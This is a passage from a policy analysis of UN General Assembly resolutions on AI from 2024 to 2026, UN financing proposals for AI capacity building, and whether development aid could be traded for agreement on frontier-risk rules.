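| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | No vote; 123 co-sponsors | Finance, training and technology transfer for developing countries | Encouragement to test systems and reduce risks before use |
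| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | No vote; more than 140 co-sponsors | Main subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica, as co-facilitators | No vote | A topic for the dialogue; voluntary travel support | A topic for the dialogue; annual report by the panel |
| Resolution 80/173, December 2025 | Albania and Kenya, as co-facilitators | No vote | Fellowship for officials; survey of UN training | No new commitment specific to AI |
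| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Secretary-General, who proposed the names | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | None | None |
| Draft on the panel and dialogue, November 2026 | Russia | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, in committee | Skills, technology transfer and digital divides | Human rights; civilian uses only |

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) traces the first resolution to voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. According to an administration official, the same commitments led to a G7 code of conduct. The 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that November then agreed on a framework based on the same principles.

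In their commitments to the White House, the companies had promised to test their models for dangers and guard them against theft, but had promised almost nothing to poor countries. The title of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution, however, ended with "for sustainable development", and in the first numbered paragraph governments resolved to bridge AI divides between and within countries. In a later paragraph, they called for urgent work on finance, training, technical assistance and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The development paragraphs were therefore added between the White House commitments and the resolution's adoption by the General Assembly, where developing countries hold more than two thirds of the votes.

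This doesn't show that the paragraphs were added in exchange for anyone's support. The official explained the origins of the safety half of the text, but not the development half. Developing countries may have demanded the paragraphs, or American diplomats may have anticipated what those countries wanted and included the paragraphs in their first draft, which would have made bargaining over them unnecessary. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the finished text.

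Governments went somewhat further on risk in this resolution than in the Compact six months later, by encouraging measures to identify, test for and reduce the risks of AI systems before they are deployed. The wording is voluntary and applies to hiring tools as well as frontier models. The Assembly also highlighted human rights at every stage from design to use, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

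Both sides had reason to be satisfied with the result. The United States turned its preferred phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy", into agreed language, which diplomats have relied on ever since. Developing countries got means of implementation into a text sponsored by the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, although the text did not specify an amount, a date or a donor.

China's resolution followed on 1 July and is the only one of the six decisions mainly about capacity building. Governments called for more cooperation on skills and technology, both between rich and poor countries and among developing countries. They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China considers American export controls on processors discriminatory, so the phrase served its interests as well as the G77's. The governments mostly repeated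 the American wording on risk.

China was one of the American text's 123 co-sponsors, by Morning Star's count, and the United States supported the Chinese text. A spokesman for the American mission said at the time that its diplomats had negotiated the Chinese text so that it would further the approach they had set out in March.

Of the six decisions, these two come closest to a trade, since the Assembly passed a safety text with Chinese backing and, three months later, a capacity-building text with American backing. But the two governments exchanged only endorsements, and neither promised the other, or anyone else, money or processors. Each text also covered some of the other's subject, so neither government had to accept much that it disliked. Even without an understanding between them, both had good reason to avoid being the country that opposed safe AI or help for poor countries.

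### The terms of the panel and the dialogue

The Compact's negotiators left the details of the two new UN bodies to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. In *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), Spain's Foreign Ministry took the lack of a vote as a sign of broad support.

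The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it. They may write shorter briefs on particular themes when they think it necessary, and these are the closest remaining substitute for the early warnings in the Compact's zero draft.

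The dialogue lasts up to two days a year. Governments listed seven topics for it, of which the first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the second is capacity gaps. The others include human rights, human oversight and open AI models. All seven fall under the general purpose of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. Diplomats can raise loss of control under the first topic, but those who would rather not discuss it can point to the general purpose.

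The governments avoided any new obligation to pay. They would build capacity through "existing" UN and other mechanisms, and the Secretary-General would staff both bodies from existing resources. They encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily to the travel of participants from developing countries. Donors must make these contributions public, presumably to prevent them from secretly buying influence over who attends. In April 2026 the G77 asked what had happened to the travel support, though no one had committed to fund it.

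Developing countries did better on representation. The panel and the dialogue each have two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country. No more than two panel members may share a nationality, so the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, can have at most four of the forty seats between them. This limit makes the panel more representative but may leave it with fewer people who have worked on frontier systems.

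The European Union got the scientific independence it wanted for the panel and a dialogue open to companies and civil society. According to the UN's record, Denmark, speaking for the EU, also said that the two bodies would build member states' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences". Holding a meeting is a very cheap form of capacity building. If donors can count the dialogue as help delivered, they have already done their part, and developing countries have little left to bargain for.

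Two later events scheduled in the resolution could matter more than anything in the first report. In 2027, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in New York, are to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. This would be the dialogue's first negotiated text, and it could conceivably include a norm on frontier risk. Later, during the Compact's review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the terms of the panel and the dialogue.

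In theory, developing countries could use the review as leverage by refusing to renew the panel unless somebody pays for capacity building. But most of them want the UN to have a central role in AI, so they would be threatening to shut down something they value. The threat would put more pressure on the EU, which also values the panel, than on the United States, which does not.

### The World Summit review of December 2025

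Four months later, the Assembly reviewed twenty years of the process that began at the information society summits in Geneva and Tunis. Most of the review concerned the internet, and only four paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* deal directly with AI. Governments devoted two of these to capacity building, and in the other two they only noted the Compact's approach to AI and the work on the new UN bodies. Risk comes up only in the description of the panel's job.

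The most concrete item is a fellowship for government officials. The Assembly called on the working group that coordinates AI work across UN agencies to list the training those agencies already offered, identify gaps, and fill them, partly through this fellowship and research programmes. The group was to report to the Geneva dialogue in 2026. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that negotiators argued over these plans, which some welcomed and others worried would duplicate existing work. They apparently compromised by agreeing to use capacities that the UN already had.

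Governments were more generous to the Internet Governance Forum, which they made permanent and promised "appropriate staffing and resources". UN officials estimated that the whole resolution would cost $1,429,100, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Of this, $1,266,400 was for the department that hosts the forum's secretariat, including six posts. Most of the money was therefore probably for the forum, although the funding depended on the UN having enough cash. Governments can evidently fund a digital body from the UN's regular budget if nearly all of them want to, but they didn't do this for the fellowship.

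The G77 secured familiar wording on technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and an appeal to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. It complained that the appeal was too weak and regretted the absence of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the climate negotiations. Governments agreed to set up a task force on finance for digital development, but it must work within existing resources and report in 2027. India welcomed the fellowship but said the text could have been more ambitious about means of implementation.

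This text is difficult to explain as a trade of aid for concessions on AI safety, because rich states accepted a fellowship, a task force and some wording on technology but got no new commitment on AI risk. If they wanted something in exchange, it was more likely the permanent forum, where companies and civil society have a role, or the long passages on human rights. The aid was also so modest that they may not have expected anything in return.

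The United States let the text pass without a vote but dissociated itself from several provisions. It opposed the references to the Compact and the scientific panel, and defended sanctions as a legitimate response to threats to peace and security. Two months later it used a vote to object to the panel itself.

### The vote on the panel's members

In February 2026 the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of forty experts. Appointments like these usually pass without a vote, but the United States requested one. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted no. The other 72 member states did not vote.

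The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and said the organisation should not try to regulate or stifle new technologies. This is an odd criticism of the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies, although a government might reasonably worry about what its reports will be used to justify. The United States was the obvious country to offer capacity building in return for agreement on AI safety, but it voted against the UN's only scientific body for assessing the risks of AI.

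Ukraine abstained for a different reason, unrelated to aid. It had reservations about the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote, a complaint also unrelated to aid.

China supported the appointments to the panel and then urged it to make capacity building a "core issue" in its work, without attaching any condition to the request. The experts are free to ignore this advice because they serve in a personal capacity and the Assembly gave them a broader task.

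The European Union welcomed the panel in a statement that fifteen other states joined, including Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. All four opposed Russia's draft nine months later, even though Russia presented it as support for the panel.

### What Russia proposed in November 2026

Russia's thirteen-paragraph draft was meant to let governments take stock of the first year of the panel and dialogue and confirm their support for both, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It also listed development aims, including stronger technological capacity, technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and an end to digital divides. The state broadcaster Vesti summarised the message as a demand that AI not become the monopoly of chosen states or companies.

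The draft seems to have offered little on risk. Kommersant quotes a passage requiring respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The passage closely follows the American-led resolution of March 2024, so Russia was reusing agreed language from that resolution. The Russian reports mention no provision on testing, dangerous capabilities or the most advanced models.

Russia's UN mission presented the draft as the first single text to combine these development provisions with the support of most states that want their own digital capabilities. This gives Russia too much credit, because governments had already combined capacity building, technology transfer and cultural diversity in the Compact, which they adopted without a vote. The most distinctive addition was probably "digital sovereignty", a phrase that many Western governments distrust because a state can use it to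 justify controlling what its citizens read online.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that other delegations had accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said his team had removed the most problematic passages and accepted proposals from several regional groups, while keeping the emphasis on development.

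This is one side's account, but it is the closest thing to a negotiator's record for any of the six decisions. It describes bargaining over procedure and types of technology. Chumakov mentioned no state that wanted stronger wording on safety, or that offered to accept the development passages in exchange for it. The concessions did not prevent a vote.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Chumakov's figure of 42 appears throughout the Russian press, while EconoTimes takes 47 from the UN's press release. The UN's figure fits better with the other votes that day, because it means that 183 delegations took part in the vote on AI, compared with 184 on trade and 183 on dust storms. The lower figure would mean that only 178 took part. The press release is dated 25 November, but the vote took place earlier, since Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)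 carried the result at 04:49 GMT that day, when it was still 24 November in New York.

### The reasons that states gave

In the reasons EconoTimes reported, no opponent objected to helping poor countries. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This objection was probably about open-source technology, which Russia said it had already played down. Britain said the vote showed there was no consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

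Ireland gave the EU's reasons, saying that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks on it had begun. EconoTimes does not name the process, but it is most likely the 2027 review of the Compact. The complaint makes sense given the timetable governments had agreed in resolution 79/325, under which they would talk freely in 2026, with the co-chairs summarising the discussion, and negotiate common understandings only in 2027. A resolution that took stock of the first dialogue would make Russia's preferred wording agreed language before those negotiations began. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any process.

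Chumakov thought these reasons were pretexts. He told Sputnik that Western countries were trying to delay important decisions, and that this was especially clear in discussions of technology sharing and development assistance. He also said that some states objected to prioritizing aid for developing countries or to expressing concern about the concentration of technology in a few hands.

He may be partly right, because delegates don't always give their real reasons, and almost any objection can be called "procedural". If Russia left "on mutually agreed terms" out of the wording on technology transfer, rich states had a substantive reason to vote no, but the Russian reports do not specify whether it did. Most of these states, however, had accepted technology transfer, a fellowship and a task force on finance in the World Summit review less than a year earlier. They probably hadn't turned against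 such language by November, when it still required nothing of them.

Supporters also had reservations. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting its rules, which is close to the G77's usual position. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given to the panel and dialogue. The Canadians and Europeans had much the same concern, but Mexico, unlike them, apparently thought the problem was tolerable.

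### How far developing countries split

Supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*, the Russian parliament's newspaper. Several of them are among the developing countries with the most ambitious AI plans. Paraguay, a member of the G77, voted against the draft, as it had against the panel's members in February.

At least 47 members of the G77, more than a third of the group, opposed the draft or abstained, although Russia said the text was for their benefit. This is an estimate made without a full list of votes. In total, 104 delegations opposed the draft or abstained. About 60 UN members are outside the G77, and three of them, Russia, Belarus and Mexico, voted for the draft, so at most 57 of the 104 could have come from outside the group.

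On the same day, the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Fifty delegations withheld their support on trade, compared with 104 on Russia's AI draft. Most rich countries were probably among the fifty, given the EU's long quarrel with the committee over the bloc's carbon levy, so most of the additional 54 must have been developing countries. Developing countries could still vote together, as they did on trade, but they did not do so on the AI draft.

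Part of the explanation may be Russia itself. Many governments have avoided siding with either Russia or the West since the invasion of Ukraine, and abstaining lets them avoid that choice. The co-sponsors probably discouraged support too. The American and Chinese resolutions each had more than 120, while Russia's had four, including Belarus and North Korea. A small country that depends on European aid would think carefully before joining them.

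Abstainers may also have objected more to holding a vote than to the text itself. Developing countries have more to lose than most if the UN routinely divides over AI, because they have few other places to influence the rules. Uruguay's regret in February suggests that the G77 saw this danger when the United States called for a vote. Some G77 members could well have felt the same about a Russian draft that was certain to provoke one.

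### Why the promise of capacity building won so few votes

From 2024 to 2026, drafts with more content on capacity building did not consistently get more support. The American resolution, which was mainly about safe AI, and the Chinese one, which was almost entirely about capacity building, both passed without a vote. Russia's draft had a lot of development content but divided the membership.

A closer comparison is the same committee's regular text on information technology for development, which only Argentina and the United States opposed in 2025. Britain and Zambia were among the many states in favour, according to the United Nations. An ordinary development text can still win almost every state's vote if it comes through the usual channels. The problem with Russia's text was more likely its timing, its sponsor or the suspicion that Russia wanted to shape the 2027 review.

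These comparisons involve only a few texts, and other things changed between them, above all the American attitude to the UN. They can't show that capacity building has no effect on votes. A Russian draft without any development aims might have attracted far fewer than 79 states. But the comparisons suggest that the phrase has become so common that it no longer distinguishes one text from another. Since every sponsor includes it, a government that wants it in a text can soon get it from another sponsor.

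Zambia's abstention, which EconoTimes attributes to the lack of secured resources for poorer countries to take part in the second dialogue, looks more reasonable in this light. Zambia had helped write the Compact, leads with China a group of countries on capacity building, and had supported the committee's technology text in 2025, so it would have been a natural supporter of a development-focused AI resolution. But it lacked funding for a specific meeting, and Russia offered it another set of general aims.

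The 2027 meeting in New York is also more important than the first one, in Geneva, where a country that could not send an expert missed two days of discussion. A country without an expert in 2027 could miss the negotiation of common understandings that others will later quote as agreed language. Almost every member state has diplomats in New York, so the money is mainly needed to bring officials and specialists from capitals to advise them.

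Bringing two specialists from each of 45 poor countries, at $5,000 per person, would cost $450,000, less than a third of what the UN budgeted for the World Summit review. The governments that voted against Russia's draft could pay for this now, since resolution 79/325 already invites them to. This might be a better investment than arguing over paragraphs, because a delegation with its own expert is more likely to take an interest in frontier risk than one that is short of staff and has to follow its group.

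Russia's draft still needs the approval of the full Assembly, which is due to consider it in December. If no other states changed sides, at least 22 of those that abstained or stayed away would have to vote no for it to fail. Twenty-two more no votes would produce a tie, and the Assembly rejects a proposal that is still tied after a second vote. Such a shift is unlikely. In 2019 Russia won a committee vote on negotiating a cybercrime treaty by 88 to 58, with 34 abstentions. Nine fewer states supported the proposal in the plenary, but it still passed by 79 to 60.

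A resolution that passes narrowly can still have consequences, as the cybercrime vote did. Western states had opposed the treaty from the start, but once the Assembly had created a negotiating committee, they joined it to influence the text. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote. Russia's AI draft creates no such committee, so its opponents can ignore it more easily. The draft's influence will become clear in 2027, when delegates negotiating the common understandings look for earlier wording to copy and have to decide whether a paragraph that 57 states voted against counts as agreed language.

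## Whether promised money and technology arrive, and who else supplies them

In more than two years, the Compact's request for financing options has led to a report, a $3 billion target and a proposal for a fund. Meanwhile, China, the United States and companies from both countries have been offering developing countries models, processors and training on their own terms.

### From a request to a target

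The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, answered the request in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would bring a group of the least-equipped countries up to a basic level of skills, data and computing power within two to four years. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If the fund were split equally among all of them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million, which might pay for a modest national computing centre and its staff.

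| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Compact's zero draft includes a fund, to launch in 2025 | $100 million |
| September 2024 | Governments ask for financing options in the adopted Compact | No sum |
| July 2025 | Guterres publishes the options | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| February 2026 | Guterres calls for a fund at the New Delhi summit | $3 billion |
| July 2026 | Guterres says he will soon present recommendations for the fund | No new sum |
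| November 2026 | UN News still describes the fund as a proposal | No new sum |

The fund's target grew thirtyfold in under two years, to $3 billion. Guterres called for that amount at India's AI summit, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In the speech, which the United Nations published, he said it was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the few companies with revenues above $300 billion, and none of them had offered to contribute that share.

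In July, Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai that his recommendations for the fund would come soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, and organisers expected pledges there, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no amounts. The UN's own account, published in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), still described the fund as something that Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor may have other priorities.

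Governments have nevertheless kept their promise in the narrow sense, because they requested only a list of options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks this part of the Compact, lists a single milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as completed. The UN General Assembly has had the report since July 2025. In the World Summit review that December, it again chose to work through existing mechanisms. But it also invited the review's new finance task force to monitor financial commitments, so there may eventually be an official count of what donors have paid.

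In early 2025, an African summit on AI resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, twenty times the UN's target. Guterres cautioned in his report that several such announcements did not make clear who would pay. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from the recent announcements. In October 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in five countries while still trying to raise the money (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

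Help in kind has progressed faster. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. Nominating a centre requires little of a government that already has a suitable institute. How useful the network is to a ministry in Malawi will depend on how many training places, teachers and computing hours the centres share.

The lack of a $3 billion fund doesn't explain why smaller needs remain unmet. According to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 AI processors (quoted in Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). The count probably leaves out some commercial data centres. At roughly $40,000 each, another thousand would cost $40 million before buildings and electricity, or just over one per cent of the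 $3 billion target. Donors could pay into an existing UN pooled fund for digital projects, in which five UN organisations already take part (Digital Cooperation Fund, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All*, 2026).

### Why diplomats can't promise this money

The Compact relies on companies and foundations for money, and they decide for themselves what to give. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That is a third of what Guterres wanted for the whole world. But a European delegate could not have offered that money in exchange for a paragraph on frontier risk, and could not stop the payments if a recipient later ignored the paragraph.

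Guterres proposed governments and philanthropies as the main contributors to his fund and looked for extra income from business. One idea was for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, roughly the value of all the world's online retail sales, and $30 trillion at the lower rate. A platform that joined would also bear a cost that its competitors could avoid by staying out.

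His example of a successful small charge was the levy on airline tickets that helps fund Unitaid, a global health agency. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take 23 years to collect $3 billion. The levy is also a weak precedent for a donation, because the governments that use it, above all France, legally require passengers to pay.

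His other health example is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, showing that voluntary contributions can be very large. But governments supplied over nine tenths of the money, and they gave it to fight diseases that were killing millions of people a year. AI capacity building has no comparable emergency to persuade finance ministers to contribute, although a large AI-assisted attack on hospitals might change that.

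The most useful option for a bargain is an "AI development bond", an idea Guterres borrowed from vaccine finance. In the vaccine version, donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that the money is available at once. An AI bond would largely solve the recipients' problem of trusting donors to pay. But donors would have to keep repaying bondholders even if recipients abandoned a safety norm, and could withhold only the money that the fund had not yet handed out.

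Recipients have reason to doubt governments' non-binding promises. In 2009 rich countries promised developing countries $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. Even though that promise had a set amount, a deadline and identifiable payers, the OECD found that rich countries didn't reach the amount until 2022, and much of the money came as loans.

One option is to include the companies in the negotiations. In July 2026, the UN's telecommunications agency set up a commission that brings together heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Its roughly 44 members could promise their own money, but they chose to focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and they don't negotiate the Assembly's texts on risk.

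Even if the fund had money, Guterres's plan would tie its grants to milestones in building capacity, not to acceptance of a safety norm. Under a related idea, creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it invested the equivalent in AI, with possible milestones such as a minimum of computing power, a number of trained professionals or a national AI strategy. Companies would provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". The closest Guterres came to a condition on safety was to say that help in kind should fit "shared normative commitments", which he did not specify.

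### What China asks for

Developing countries face a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets users copy, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Users make no promise about safety, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can take back a downloaded copy.

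Even without formal conditions, the developer gains users and programmers who build on its work, and China gains influence over which systems other countries come to rely on.

China also offers training. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a capacity-building plan at the UN and promised ten courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. The plan's aims included safe, reliable and controllable AI, but Chinese officials presented safety as a subject for cooperation and did not require governments to adopt safety rules before sending people to the courses.

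The larger project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Most are low- and middle-income countries, and Mills says WAICO stresses technology transfer and development over safety and rights. That may be too simple, since China's planning agency released an action plan at the same conference with "security governance" as one of its eight areas. Neither Mills nor Tanner and colleagues mention any testing or restraint that a government must accept to join. The founding agreement may contain duties that these summaries omit, though a new organisation's real terms usually emerge later, when it begins to allocate places and projects.

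China is more likely to want diplomatic support in return. In a 2018 study of Chinese finance in Africa, Axel Dreher and colleagues found that China gave more aid in the strict sense to countries that voted with it in the General Assembly and did not recognise Taiwan. This is a correlation, and it may arise because friendly governments ask China for more. Still, it suggests that a recipient's position on Taiwan matters more to Beijing than its position on model evaluations. China also benefits from the 29 governments that have signed up to WAICO, because they form a group of states that accept its leadership on AI.

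### What the United States asks for

The American government sells more than it gives, and it is much more explicit about conditions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which a group of companies offers processors, cloud services, models and applications together. The order's stated purpose is to spread American technology, standards and governance models, and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Each package must include security measures for the AI systems, and the companies must obey American export controls. Buyers do not have to pass a law on frontier risk or support one at the UN.

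Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, American developers can choose whether to give the government early access to their most capable models. It would be odd for Washington to insist that Kenya require such access when it is voluntary in the United States.

Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths, reflects the same priorities. Its declaration is non-binding. Ten partners joined around its summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The department then advertised three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The awards will fund a platform that verifies and speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial at Panama's ports and customs.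 The sum is small compared with the UN's target, but it came from an existing budget, and applicants could bid for it within a week of the summit.

Five of the ten new partners belong to the G77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Costa Rica had helped lead the UN negotiations on the panel and the dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva. Governments evidently see no contradiction between supporting a UN process and looking for technology elsewhere.

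The strictest conditions apply to the most advanced processors. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. By Gill's figure, each licence covers at least 35 times as many processors as African researchers and developers have. The department made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In May the Emirates had also agreed to protect American technology from diversion to other countries and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a less advanced processor to China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

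These conditions have some safety value. A guarded data centre makes it harder for criminals to steal a powerful model, and a supplier that knows who is renting its processors may notice someone training a dangerous one. But their aim is to keep the technology away from China and other rivals. A customer could meet every condition and still release a model without testing whether it helps people build weapons.

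Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, announced in April 2024, came closer to being conditional on safety. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about the "secure, trusted, and responsible" development and use of AI. G42 had also been cutting its ties to Chinese suppliers, which American officials regarded as a security risk. "Responsible" could cover model testing, but American officials' most concrete demand concerned Chinese equipment.

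The United States has also long used aid to win support at the UN. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while the country held a rotating seat on the Security Council. A government that badly wants support for a resolution can therefore pay for it through bilateral aid, without mentioning the payment in the text. If a government ever buys votes for a safety norm, it will probably do so this way.

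### What companies ask for

Companies that supply AI technology mostly want customers. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a programme that offered foreign governments help building data centres in their countries and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. In return, it expected partners to invest in its Stargate data-centre project and so support continued American leadership in AI. At the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in the global South needed to speed up. He may well believe both, but a faster spread would also bring Microsoft new business.

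Companies already make access to closed models conditional on safety rules, on an enormous scale. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their systems to develop weapons or malicious software, and they can close the account of anyone they catch. They can enforce these rules without the UN because they keep the models on their own servers. But the rules cover only what individual users do, and a government's access doesn't depend on whether it regulates its own developers.

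| Offer | What the supplier asks for | Condition on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model | Keeping the copyright notice | None |
| Membership of WAICO | Support for a Chinese-led body | None reported |
| American export packages | Purchases; compliance with export controls | Security measures in each package |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains | None reported |
| Licences for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting | Indirect, through protection against theft and diversion |
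| Microsoft and G42 | Assurances to two governments | A general promise of responsible AI |
| Closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic | Fees | Bans on certain uses |

### What this does to the bargain

A country that can download a good model for free will not concede much at the UN to get one. Competition between donors has weakened lenders' terms before. Diego Hernandez found in a 2017 study of African countries that the World Bank attached about 15 per cent fewer conditions to its loans for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. The World Bank had money to lend and staff to enforce its terms. A UN fund that starts without money or staff would have to offer even easier terms.

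The effect is weaker for processors. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A free model is of limited use to a government without machines to run it on. The Gulf states accepted inspections, reporting and investment obligations because nobody else could sell them comparable processors in such quantities. Their deals show that buyers will accept conditions when a supplier controls something scarce. A government can also use access to closed models as leverage. The Trump administration placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models in 2026, and Kerry thought this had badly damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

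In principle, Washington could therefore make model testing a condition of a chip licence now. It has the leverage and the legal machinery, but it prefers to use them for security, investment and keeping China out. The European governments that would like a safety norm do not make the leading AI processors, and the UN has none to offer. This split between the states that want the norm and the state that controls the scarce goods weakens the supposed bargain more than the empty fund does, because money could fill the fund. Several governments and researchers have still proposed ways to attach safety conditions to access. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before entering a market.

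Competition between suppliers may also help developing countries. In the 1950s India obtained steel plants from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain, partly because neither side in the Cold War wanted to leave India to the other. A government today can use a Chinese offer to get a lower price from an American company, or join both camps. Countries can also develop alternatives together. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House.

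This argument is right about access, at least for countries that suppliers want to win over, such as India and the Gulf states. But Guterres wrote in his 2025 report that private companies' involvement in building AI capacity in the least-equipped countries is "extremely low to non-existent". A UN fund would face little competition there, so its help would be worth more to the recipients, and it could probably ask for more in return.

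Competition could even improve safety if buyers demanded it. Mia Mottley was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Mottley wants the customer to set safety conditions, whereas in the usual account of the bargain rich states attach them to what they give. A single island has little power to insist on such a clause, but a company losing customers to a free Chinese model might accept one to keep a dozen governments as clients.

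A government with a kill switch needs staff who can judge when to use it. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber and other digital incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill quoted before the summit. Suppliers have little commercial reason to pay for more teams, since a competent one may advise its government to switch off their products. The UN's donors could offer to pay for them without being undercut by DeepSeek or Nvidia, and the teams would cost far less than a data centre.

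## How putting development first changes what is negotiated

Incident-response teams for poor countries would count as both development aid and AI safety, but UN diplomats usually discuss the two under separate headings, and development tends to come first. Governments that put development first treat AI governance mainly as a matter of closing gaps in access and wealth, with risk as one item within it. This framing could affect an agreement on frontier risk even if nobody offered aid in exchange for rules.

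| Possible effect | For an agreement | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Harmful | Development takes up the speaking time and the paragraphs |
| Dilution | Harmful | "Safety" grows to cover so much that frontier risk is one item among many |
| Delay | Harmful | States postpone rules on risk until somebody pays for the capacity to apply them |
| Suspicion | Harmful | Governments see rules on risk as a device to keep poorer countries behind |
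| Attendance | Helpful | States that came for development are in the room when others discuss risk |
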